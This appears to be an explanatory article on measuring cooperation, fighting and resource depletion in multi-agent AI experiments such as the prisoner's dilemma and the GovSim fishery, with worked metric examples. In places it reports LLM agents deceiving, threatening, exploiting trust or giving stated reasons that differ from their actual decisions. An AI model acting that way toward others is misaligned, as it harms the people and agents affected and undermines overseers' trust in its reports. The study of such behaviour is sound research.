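# Measuring yielding, fighting and cooperation in multi-agent AI conflict experiments

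## What a conflict experiment is and what it records

A multi-agent conflict experiment places two or more AI agents in a situation where their interests clash and records what each of them does. Researchers use such experiments to find out whether AI systems share, give way, retaliate or attack. The method predates AI agents. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma game 100 times in a row, according to the entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They wanted to see whether people would settle on the outcome that the new theory of games predicted. Researchers now give the same game to language models, with the rules presented as text.

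### The agents and their interests

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds software that converts the state of the environment into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model, converts the reply into an action and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this software scaffolding in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. An experiment therefore tests the model and its scaffolding together. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that an agent's behavior depends on the model and its memory, tools and surroundings. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording the prompt or adding one tool in effect produces a different agent.

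Several of the measures in use come from work on reinforcement learning agents, an older kind of agent that starts out acting at random and learns from rewards. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained such agents for 40 million steps. Unlike these agents, an LLM agent reads written rules, so it may react to the word "attack" as well as to the reward for attacking.

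*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts groups of LLM agents by how closely their goals align. Cooperative agents want the same outcome, while competitive agents want opposite outcomes, as in chess. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price. Nearly all real strategic interactions are mixed-motive, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

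A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a game in which an agent that cooperates gives up something and brings the group several times as much, yet each agent does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

### Three basic situations

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the agent's own payoff, and the second is the other agent's.

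| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other agent defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more either way, so two agents that follow this reasoning get 1 point each instead of the 3 they could have had. These payoffs are called temptation (T = 5), reward (R = 3), punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Any numbers in the order T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) and *SODE* (2026) all use the common values 5, 3, 1 and 0, while Leibo and colleagues set T at 4.

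Experimenters usually repeat the game, and what agents know about when it will end affects their incentive to cooperate. An agent that knows which round is the last can defect in it without fear of retaliation. Once both agents expect that, they have the same reason to defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. *SODE* gives agents the exact number of rounds in the prompt, while *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* gives them the probability that another round will follow. The two papers use the same payoff table, but their cooperation rates are not directly comparable because this difference changes the strategic situation.

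Chicken takes its name from two drivers who race toward each other. The one who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves both may die. With the payoffs of Leibo and colleagues it looks like this:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, an agent's best move is the opposite of the other agent's. It earns 4 instead of 3 by going straight against an agent that swerves, and 1 instead of 0 by swerving against an agent that goes straight. Both agents do worst when neither swerves, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma an agent does worst when it cooperates alone. Chicken's payoffs are the same for both agents, so they give no reason for one rather than the other to yield.

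Leibo and colleagues define social dilemmas with one set of conditions that covers both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Mutual cooperation must be better for a player than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2R > T + S). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. They have both motives in the Prisoner's Dilemma but only greed in Chicken. Chicken would not count as a social dilemma under the stricter definition of Tewolde and colleagues, because defecting is not always the better move.

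Biologists call Chicken the hawk-dove game. Two animals meet over food, and each can fight (hawk) or hold back (dove). If the food is worth 4 points, a hawk takes all 4 from a dove, two doves get 2 each on average, and each of two hawks is equally likely to win the food or be injured. If an injury subtracts 8 points, two hawks can expect (4 − 8)/2 = −2 each, and the game is Chicken. If an injury subtracts only 2, they can expect +1 each, fighting is the better choice whatever the other animal does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. An experimenter can therefore turn one game into the other by changing one number in the prompt.

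Experiments with a shared renewable resource need a set of rules rather than a payoff table. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five LLM agents fish one lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, the software carries out all the catches at once and publishes them, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

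If five agents each catch 10 tons from a stock of 100, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, and the agents can continue indefinitely. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10, only 40 tons remain, and they grow to 80. The greedy agent has gained 10 tons, but the five can now take only 40 tons a month in total without shrinking the stock further, down from 50. It has harmed the others by depleting the shared stock, without attacking anyone. A purely selfish agent that looks far enough ahead also has reason to hold back, so overfishing may come from greed or from miscalculation, and the catch figures look the same in both cases.

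### What the software stores

A run is one complete play, and runs with identical settings form a condition. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a run of the Prisoner's Dilemma lasts ten rounds and each condition has 30 runs. Repetition is necessary because LLM agents can act differently under identical settings. Two agents make 600 choices in 30 such runs, but choices in the same run are not independent because later ones can depend on earlier ones, so researchers usually treat the run as the unit of statistical analysis.

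Within a run, the software records each agent's data at each step. In an invented example, two agents, A and B, built on the same model, gather loaves on a small map and lose a little energy every step. At step 31, A has no food and B has two loaves, and A takes one of them. The log might contain the following:

| Field | Entry for agent A, step 31 |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The rules, the map, both agents' food and energy, the last ten moves, the legal actions |
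| Reply | Several sentences about A's low energy, then a final line with the action "take" and the target B |
| Parsed action | Take, target B |
| Reward | A gains 1, B loses 1 |
| Message | To B: "I need this more than you do." |

The record should include the prompt because it can explain an agent's behavior. *SODE*, for example, includes the goal "Maximize your total score over the episode" in its prompt. An agent that defects when given this goal may be following instructions.

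An agent may cooperate for several rounds so that it can exploit the other's trust later, and until then its moves look friendly. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyzes moves, written reasoning and messages separately. The reasoning can reveal a plan that isn't visible in the moves, although Reid and colleagues caution that an agent's stated reasons may not match the computation that produced its action.

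### From one reply to "this model is aggressive"

Between A's reply and a published claim about the model lie several decisions, and each can go wrong.

The software first has to find the action in the reply. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), it looks for a final line that begins with the word CONTRIBUTION. If A's reply breaks off before the action line, the software might record a default move that A never chose. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), empty replies were recorded as defections.

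The researcher then has to decide whether to classify "take" as an attack, theft or ordinary foraging. That depends largely on facts the action word leaves out, such as whether B had agreed to share, whether the rules make carried food anyone's property, and whether A had another way to eat. Researchers who study reinforcement learning agents face the same decision. In the Gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes a rival from play for a while after two hits. The researchers used beam firings, including misses, as their measure of aggressiveness, reasoning that hitting a rival earns nothing directly and that only competition over apples could motivate it.

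The rate of a coded act depends on what the researcher divides by. Suppose the food experiment has 20 runs of 50 steps, which makes 2,000 agent-steps. Agents have 40 chances to take food, each arising when one agent stands next to another that is carrying some. They take it 12 times, all within five of the runs. Taking then occurs in 0.6% of agent-steps, 30% of opportunities and 25% of runs. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression from a reader who saw another. Leibo and colleagues divided beam firings by the time during which both agents were in play, so time when an agent had no target did not lower the rate.

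An index combines several rates into one score. Suppose the researcher averages the share of opportunities at which agents took food (30%), the share of messages that contained a threat (10%) and the share of requests for food that agents refused (80%). The index is 40. A second model whose agents never take food, threaten in 20% of messages and refuse every request also scores 40. The index doesn't show that only the first model's agents took food, which is the behavior the researcher set out to study. Xie and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping separate scores for moves, reasoning and messages.

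A label such as "aggressive" also needs a cut-off. Leibo and colleagues use two. They classify a policy, meaning an agent's whole way of choosing actions, as cooperative if its aggressiveness is below the lower cut-off and as defecting if it is above the upper one. Policies in between get neither label. With a single cut-off, two nearly identical agents can get opposite labels.

The final step is to conclude from a score of 40 that "this model is aggressive." The score came from one prompt, one set of scaffolding, one kind of opponent and a map on which food was scarce. Whether it measures aggression at all, or mainly a response to low energy, is a question of construct validity. A separate question is whether the result would hold elsewhere. Reid and colleagues ask, for example, whether an agent that is greedy in a stylized prisoner's dilemma will also be greedy in a complex negotiation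 over resources. The evidence in the invented case supports the narrower claim that agents built on this model, with this prompt and on this map, took food on 30% of the occasions when they could.

### Outcomes and acts

A measure of acts counts what an agent did, such as how often it took food, fired a beam or cooperated. A measure of outcomes describes what happened to the group, such as how much everyone collected, how evenly, and how long a shared resource lasted. Many experiments report both. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) scores a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by cooperation rate, an act measure, and average payoff, an outcome measure. Piatti and colleagues report survival time, total gain and equality as outcomes, and "over-usage", the percentage of catches that exceed the sustainable level, as a measure of acts.

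The two kinds of measure can give different results for the same event. When A takes B's loaf, an act measure records a hostile act, but the group's total food doesn't change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines conflict by outcome alone, as any result in which one agent could be made better off without making another worse off. By that definition, mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is conflict. The result in which one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0 is not, because the loser can gain only at the winner's expense, even though many readers would find this result uglier than mutual defection.

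Hostile acts can even accompany a better result for the group. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents harvest apples that grow back faster where more apples remain, and each agent has a beam that removes another from play for 25 steps. After an early phase of overharvesting, the agents learned to use the beam more, and the group's harvest rose. Fewer agents were picking at any moment, so the apples had time to regrow.

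Three imaginary ten-round runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, show why one number is not enough.

| What happens | Cooperation rate | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate for five rounds, then both defect for five | 50% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A and B take turns exploiting each other | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A always cooperates, B always defects | 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

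The cooperation rate is the same in all three runs. The total score is lower in the first run than in the other two, but it is the same when the agents take turns as when A gets nothing. The gap between the agents' scores is large only in the run where A gets nothing. It is zero in both the first run and the turn-taking run, even though each agent earns 5 points more by taking turns.

The obvious score for a single agent is its own return, and for a team with one shared goal it is the team's total. When interests are mixed, any single score has to set how many extra points for B make up for a point that A loses, and the game doesn't specify that rate. Perolat and colleagues concluded that no single measure could adequately track such a system and reported four: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Piatti and colleagues followed their example with LLM agents. Even peace, whose name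 most suggests behavior, measures consequences. It counts the steps that agents spend in play, so a shot that hits lowers it and a shot that misses leaves it unchanged.

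## Collective welfare, equality and sustainability

Perolat and colleagues calculate efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace from two records: the reward each agent gets at each step, and whether the agent is in play or sitting out after a hit. Suppose N agents play a run of T steps, and the return $R_i$ of agent i is the sum of its rewards over the run. For a single run, the four formulas are:

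$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i R_i$$

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i$$

$$P = \frac{NT - \sum_{i,t} I_{i,t}}{T}$$

The published formulas for U, S and P also average over runs.

The utilitarian metric U, also called efficiency, is the group's reward per step. It equals the sum of all agents' returns divided by the number of steps.

E is equality, or one minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. $|R_i - R_j|$ is the gap between the returns of agents i and j. The double sum adds the gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice, and the denominator scales the result by the group's total return.

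Sustainability, S, is the average of $t_i$ over all agents, where $t_i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ collected a reward. In a run of 1,000 steps, a group that harvests at a steady pace to the end scores about 500, while one that strips the map in the first 200 steps scores about 100. S depends on when agents collect rewards, not how many they collect, so a group whose agents each pick a single apple at step 990 scores 990. If an agent collects nothing, its $t_i$ is undefined.

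P is peace, the average number of agents in play. The indicator $I_{i,t}$ equals 1 if agent i is sitting out at step t after a hit, and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of agent-steps lost to hits, out of a total of NT. Suppose 12 agents play 1,000 steps and the beam hits 48 times, each time removing an agent for 25 steps. The group loses 1,200 agent-steps, and P is 10.8 instead of 12.

### What the equality score shows

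Here is how total return and equality compare for some invented groups of four agents:

| Returns | Total | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 1 |
| 25, 5, 5, 5 | 40 | 0.625 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 60, 20, 20, 20 | 120 | 0.75 |
| 40, 40, 40, 0 | 120 | 0.75 |

For the returns 25, 5, 5 and 5, three pairs of agents have a gap of 20 and the other pairs have no gap. Counting each pair twice gives 120. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, so the Gini coefficient is 120/320 = 0.375 and equality is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. A group in which everyone got 10 has the same total return, 40, but an equality of 1. Equality would also be 1 if everyone got only 2, so both measures are needed to tell the three groups apart.

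The last two groups score the same on both measures. In one, a single agent took half of everything and the others got 20 each. In the other, three agents did equally well and the fourth got nothing. If agents need food to survive, the first group has one rich agent and the second has one dead agent, a difference visible only in the individual returns.

The lowest possible equality depends on group size. If one agent takes everything, the Gini coefficient is (N − 1)/N, so equality is 1/N: 0.5 for two agents, 0.2 for five and 0.08 for twelve. A score of 0.5 is therefore the worst possible for a pair but not for a larger group. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) replaces N in the denominator with N − 1, so the lowest possible equality is 0 for every group size.

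The two versions can give very different numbers for the same behavior. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow in an orchard only if someone leaves it to clean a river. When they gave both agents the pair's average reward, one agent cleaned the river and the other picked almost all the apples. They report an equality of 0.06, while the formula of Perolat and colleagues would give 0.53. Both agents were learning to maximize the joint reward, so the unequal result came from a division of labor rather than selfishness.

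Negative returns are a worse problem for the equality formula. In the games that Wei and colleagues used, an agent can punish another, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the punisher. Early in training the agents acted at random and punished often, and in Cleanup every training method produced negative returns. If four agents finish with 10, 10, 10 and −20, the formula of Perolat and colleagues gives an equality of −1.25. If they finish with −10, −10, −10 and −20, it gives 1.15, which is above the score of 1 for perfect equality. If the returns add up to zero, the formula divides by zero. Perolat and colleagues avoided the problem because the target of a hit in their game loses time but no points. When attacks do take away points, experimenters can't fix the problem by adding a constant to make every return positive, because the constant changes the score. For example, adding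 10 points to each return in the group with 25, 5, 5 and 5 raises equality from 0.625 to 0.81.

### Four numbers for the same welfare

Papers also differ in how they normalize collective welfare. Perolat and colleagues describe U in words as an average over players, but their formula divides by the number of steps. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, use the plain sum of all rewards. Piatti and colleagues report the average catch per agent, together with the group's catch as a percentage of a benchmark.

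If five agents in the fishing lake from the previous section each catch 10 tons a month for 12 months, the plain sum is 600 tons. That is 50 tons per step or 120 tons per agent, and the percentage is 100. All four numbers describe the same run, and a paper could call any of them "welfare," "efficiency" or "gain."

Some papers report gains per agent and others report them for the whole group, so the figures can't always be compared directly. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed the conversations from the lake experiment and tested two ways of reasoning. Groups whose agents tried to predict one another's moves reached a "total gain" of 207, summed over all agents. Groups whose agents worked out a division of labor from the shared situation and their own public role reached 400. The best model that Piatti and colleagues tested had a gain of 66 per agent, or 330 tons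 for a group of five.

### Welfare recovered while peace fell

The training history that Perolat and colleagues recorded shows why they wanted several measures. They divide it into three phases.

In the phase called naivety, which lasted about 900 episodes (runs), agents began by wandering at random and picking apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to the highest level it would reach. The agents found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it, so peace rose. They also learned to head for dense patches of apples, and sustainability slowly declined.

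In the tragedy phase that followed, the agents became so good at harvesting that the apples had no time to grow back. Sustainability dropped suddenly, and then efficiency fell too. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when they acted at random, and the map was bare about halfway through an episode.

The recovery, which the researchers call maturity, began at around episode 1,500. Agents discovered that when apples were scarce, they could hit a rival with the beam and take the apples it would have picked. They later used the beam even when apples were less scarce. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels. The beam helped the group by keeping some agents from harvesting. When the researchers disabled it and trained the agents again, the harvest was much less sustainable.

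Efficiency was thus about the same at the start and end of training, so it cannot by itself distinguish a group of agents that wander harmlessly from one whose members constantly knock each other out of play. The peace measure can, but it would be a poor guide by itself because it had risen during the phase that led to the collapse.

In another experiment, the researchers let only one of twelve agents use the beam. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. It collected more apples than the others while moving over a smaller part of the map. The researchers also found more inequality on maps where agents could shut each other out of an area.

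### The measures in GovSim

Piatti and colleagues adapted the measures for LLM agents in GovSim, the simulation with the fishing lake. The last column of this table shows the values when five agents each catch 10 tons every month.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Last month in which the stock is above 5 tons | 12 |
| Survival rate | Share of runs that last all 12 months | 100% |
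| Gain | An agent's total catch, averaged over agents | 120 tons |
| Efficiency | The group's total catch as a percentage of 600 tons, with a ceiling of 100% | 100% |
| Equality | One minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total catches | 1 |
| Over-usage | Share of individual catches above the sustainability threshold | 0% |

Piatti and colleagues replace the average collection time with survival time, which is easier to interpret. They have no measure of peace because their agents cannot attack each other; researchers who let LLM agents attack each other usually count the attacks. Piatti and colleagues label their equality measure "(in)equality," although a high score means equal shares. Some later papers report the Gini coefficient itself, which is low when shares are equal.

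The benchmark of 600 tons comes from the sustainability threshold, the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock as large as this month's. With a full lake the threshold is 50 tons a month, or 600 tons over 12 months. This benchmark is reasonable for a lake that can always grow back to 100 tons, but not for every resource. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, a GovSim study by Rehm (2026), includes a lake whose capacity shrinks to 56 tons. A group there can sustainably catch only 28 tons a month, so even perfect management looks inefficient against a monthly benchmark of 50. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) criticizes the GovSim literature more broadly for leaving open which benchmark to use. It compares agents with both the plan that a single manager of the whole resource would choose and the use expected when nobody cooperates.

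A more basic problem with over-usage is that the published formula compares each agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. If five agents each catch 20 tons from a full lake, they empty it, but over-usage should be 0% because no agent has exceeded the 50-ton threshold. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reports an over-usage of 100% for exactly these catches, which would make sense if the software compared each catch with a fair share of 10 tons. Rehm applied the formula as written and found that it flagged at most about 1% of catches, too few to tell one condition from another. Rehm replaced it with "overshoot," the share of rounds in which the group's total catch exceeds half the lake's capacity. Over-usage figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same version of the measure.

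### What groups of language models did

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and in two other scenarios with the same mathematics, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o groups did best, keeping the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, with an efficiency of 55% and an equality of 0.944. Claude-3 Opus groups did so in 46.7% of runs and GPT-4-turbo groups in 40%. Groups built on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Claude-3 Haiku exhausted the resource in the first month of every run.

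In GovSim, a group that empties the lake at once still catches 100 tons, or 20 tons per agent, so immediate collapse appears in the tables as an efficiency of 16.7% rather than zero. Equality scores barely distinguish such groups from successful ones. The Claude-3 Haiku groups collapsed but scored 0.91, close to GPT-4o's 0.944, because their agents caught almost equal amounts.

Equality was more useful when one agent behaved differently from the rest. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Equality fell from 0.944 to 0.717, and the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch, then cut back after the others talked to it.

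Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery test and added newer models:

| Model | Survival time | Gain per agent | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 months | 120.0 tons | 100% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 months | 119.4 tons | 99.5% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 12 months | 71.3 tons | 59.4% | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 month | 20.0 tons | 16.7% | 1.00 |

The GPT-4o-mini agents are a real example of the equal but poor group. They split all the fish in the lake into five equal shares and caught them in a month. The GPT-4o agents fished too little instead. They survived the full year but left about 40% of the sustainable catch in the water, a loss that survival time alone does not measure.

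The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt stating how much each agent could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount. With this addition, GPT-4o-mini groups lasted 12 months with perfect scores on every measure. The original collapse may therefore have come more from problems with arithmetic or coordination than from greed.

Newer models still have this problem. Rehm tested eight of them, with five runs per model, in a version of the fishery where agents can starve. Each agent needs seven tons a round, and one that catches less and can't cover the gap from savings drops out permanently. A healthy lake can supply 50 tons a round, and the five agents together need only 35. Even so, all five survived all 12 rounds in just 52.5% of runs.

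The models failed in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 groups overfished in every round and destroyed the lake after 2.6 rounds on average, with nearly equal catches (a Gini coefficient of 0.048). GPT-5.4 Mini groups never overfished and lost no agents, but their efficiency was 70%, or seven tons per agent per round, the minimum needed to survive.

With Mistral Large 3, the lake survived in every run, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents did. Overshoot was zero, so the lake must have grown back to 100 tons after every round, and the agents that dropped out starved because they caught too little. As in the last phase of the 2017 experiment, the resource was safe but many of the harvesters were gone, although here no one had forced them out. GovSim's original survival rate counts these runs as successes. Rehm added a stricter measure, on which Mistral Large 3 scored 0%, that counts a run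 as a success only if it lasts all 12 rounds and no agent starves.

Rehm also let the agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. In the healthy lake, the share of runs without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the lake that shrank to 56 tons and could not feed everyone, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

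### Composite scores

Having five or six measures for every model makes it tempting to combine them into one, as Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) did in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, a study of how one bad actor affects a GovSim group. They gave one of the four agents in each group a plan for uncooperative behavior. There were six kinds of plan: greed, deception, threats, punishment, grabbing resources early, and panic buying. A language model drafted several plans for each run. The software discarded those that broke the rules and, after each turn, revised the best remaining plan to fit the conversation.

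Fully cooperative groups of GPT-5-mini agents lasted all 12 months without overusing the resource, while groups with one uncooperative agent lasted 6 months on average. In a comparison that used GPT-4.1-mini, greed and early grabbing led to the fastest collapses. Punishment did the least harm, because the punishing agent acted only after others had overused the resource.

The researchers summarize each group's results in a score called system health:

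$$H = 100 \times \frac{\hat{m} + \hat{q} + \hat{g} + (1-\hat{e}) + (1-\hat{o})}{5}$$

The letters stand for survival time (m), survival rate (q), gain (g), inequality (e, the Gini coefficient) and over-usage (o). The hat means each value is divided by a maximum.

Each component can contribute up to 20 points, and a group with equal shares gets all 20 equality points even if it collapses immediately. For example, the GPT-4o-mini groups of Curvo and colleagues emptied the lake in one month, which is about the worst thing a group can do in this game. With maxima of 12 months and 120 tons, they get 1.7 points for survival time, 3.3 for gain and 20 for equality, a total of 25 out of 100. If over-usage is calculated with the published formula, it is 0% for these groups, and their score rises to 45.

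Changing the weights reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five components but gives gain and equality half the weight of the other three. Equal shares then add 12.5 points, and the GPT-4o-mini groups would score 16.7, or 41.7 with the published over-usage formula. A composite score could avoid the problem by multiplying equality by efficiency, so that equal shares of very little would add very little.

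The choice of maximum for each measure matters even more than the weights. The scores that Kulshreshtha and colleagues report can be reproduced exactly by dividing each measure by the larger of the same model's two values, one from its cooperative groups and one from its uncooperative groups. This method compares a model that always fails only with its own failures. The table compares the published scores with scores recalculated using fixed maxima (12 months, 100% survival, 120 tons, a Gini coefficient of 1 and 100% over-usage).

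| Group | Survival time | Survival rate | Gain | Gini | Over-usage | Published health | Fixed maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all cooperative | 1.0 months | 0% | 20.0 tons | 0.05 | 43% | 64.0 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, one uncooperative agent | 6.0 months | 20% | 55.1 tons | 0.20 | 17.4% | 23.2 | 55.7 |

The Mistral-7B groups collapsed in the first month, but no Mistral-7B group did better, so they got full marks for survival time and gain. The GPT-5-mini groups lasted six times as long and caught nearly three times as much, but their published score was less than half that of the Mistral-7B groups. Scoring both against fixed maxima puts the GPT-5-mini groups ahead. The published scores therefore cannot show which model's groups were healthier, though they can still show that an uncooperative agent made things worse for a given model. GPT-5-mini's survival time fell from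 12 months to 6, which supports that finding without a composite score.

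## Cooperation rates and what they leave out

When a game offers one cooperative move and one selfish move, the cooperation rate is the share of an agent's moves that are cooperative. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) defines it as the sum of two shares:

$$C = v_{CC} + v_{CD}$$

An agent's cooperation rate is $v_{CC} + v_{CD}$, where $v_{CC}$ is the share of rounds in which both agents cooperate and $v_{CD}$ is the share in which the agent cooperates and the other defects. The rate therefore doesn't distinguish mutual cooperation from being exploited.

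### First and last moves

First-move cooperation is the share of matches in which an agent cooperates in the opening round, before it has seen any of its opponent's moves. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, compared this rate with the overall cooperation rate in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. Six agents built on the same model played one another, either as individuals or in two teams whose members played only against the other team. The prompt called the moves "action a" and "action b" and did not identify the opponent in the first round.

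| Model | Individual play, all rounds | Individual play, first round | Team play, all rounds | Team play, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 27% | 23% | 26% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 29% | 13% | 29% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 61% | 59% | 71% |

Phi4 agents were equally cooperative in the first round of both tournaments, so their lower overall cooperation rate in team play came from later rounds.

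Tonini and Galke call the first-round figure "one-shot cooperation," but their agents knew that a match could continue, so an agent could cooperate in the first round to gain in later ones. Measuring one-shot cooperation requires a game with a single round. People cooperate about 37% of the time in such games, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso (2026) cites in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

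Affonso had 25 models play against one another and against fixed strategies. Overall cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates don't show how models behave in a known final round, when cooperating can't encourage the other player to cooperate later. Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated 56.2% of the time overall, stayed above 54% through round 9 and then dropped to 0% in round 10, the last round. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in that round, while people typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Opus may value cooperation itself, or it may simply not reason backward from the end of the game, and Affonso's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

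### Always cooperating and copying the opponent

Two well-known strategies show how much a cooperation rate depends on the opponent. One always cooperates, and the other, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In this table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Agent | Opponent | Agent's moves | Opponent's moves | Agent's cooperation rate | Agent's points |
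|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Itself | C C C C C | C C C C C | 100% | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | Itself | C C C C C | C C C C C | 100% | 15 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | C C C C C | D D D D D | 100% | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | C D D D D | D D D D D | 20% | 4 |

An agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat both cooperate in every round when paired with a copy of themselves, so extra runs would not distinguish them. Against an agent that always defects, the first still cooperates in every round, while tit-for-tat cooperates only in the first round, which is 20% of a five-round game and 10% of a ten-round game. Many experiments use groups built on a single model, so a perfect cooperation rate in them may come from an agent that anyone could exploit or from one that would retaliate immediately.

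### Measuring reactions

Conditional cooperation rates address this problem. Let $p$ be the probability that an agent cooperates after its opponent cooperated, and $q$ the probability that it cooperates after its opponent defected. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls $p - q$ the degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for an agent that always cooperates or always defects. If nobody defects, as in the first two rows of the table, $q$ cannot be estimated, so the experiment has to include opponents that sometimes defect.

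Papers use the same words for different rates. Affonso calls $p$ "reciprocation" and $q$ "forgiveness." Xie and colleagues define reciprocation as $p - q$, and forgiveness as the probability of cooperating with an opponent that defected two rounds ago but cooperated in the last round. Tit-for-tat's forgiveness is therefore 0% by Affonso's definition and 100% by theirs.

Habit can also look like reciprocity. Suppose two agents ignore each other and repeat their first move forever. In half of the runs both happen to start with cooperation, and in the other half both start with defection. In the pooled data, agents always cooperate after their partner cooperates and never after their partner defects, so $p - q$ is 1.

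*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) separates reciprocity (how much an agent follows its partner's last move) from persistence (how much it repeats its own) by recording both agents' previous moves. It then compares the probability that the agent cooperates after each of the four combinations of those moves. The LLM agents in that study followed their own last move more strongly than their partner's. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) applies the same idea to groups, using the level of cooperation among an agent's neighbors instead of a single partner's move.

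The amount of history in the prompt can also affect the cooperation rate, since an agent can't react to moves that aren't shown to it. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout agents playing a public goods game cooperated 100% of the time with no past rounds in the prompt and about 70% of the time with 80, while Llama-3.3-70B agents stayed at 100%.

### Contributions to a public good

In a public goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. The software multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Researchers usually report the average contribution instead of counting cooperative moves.

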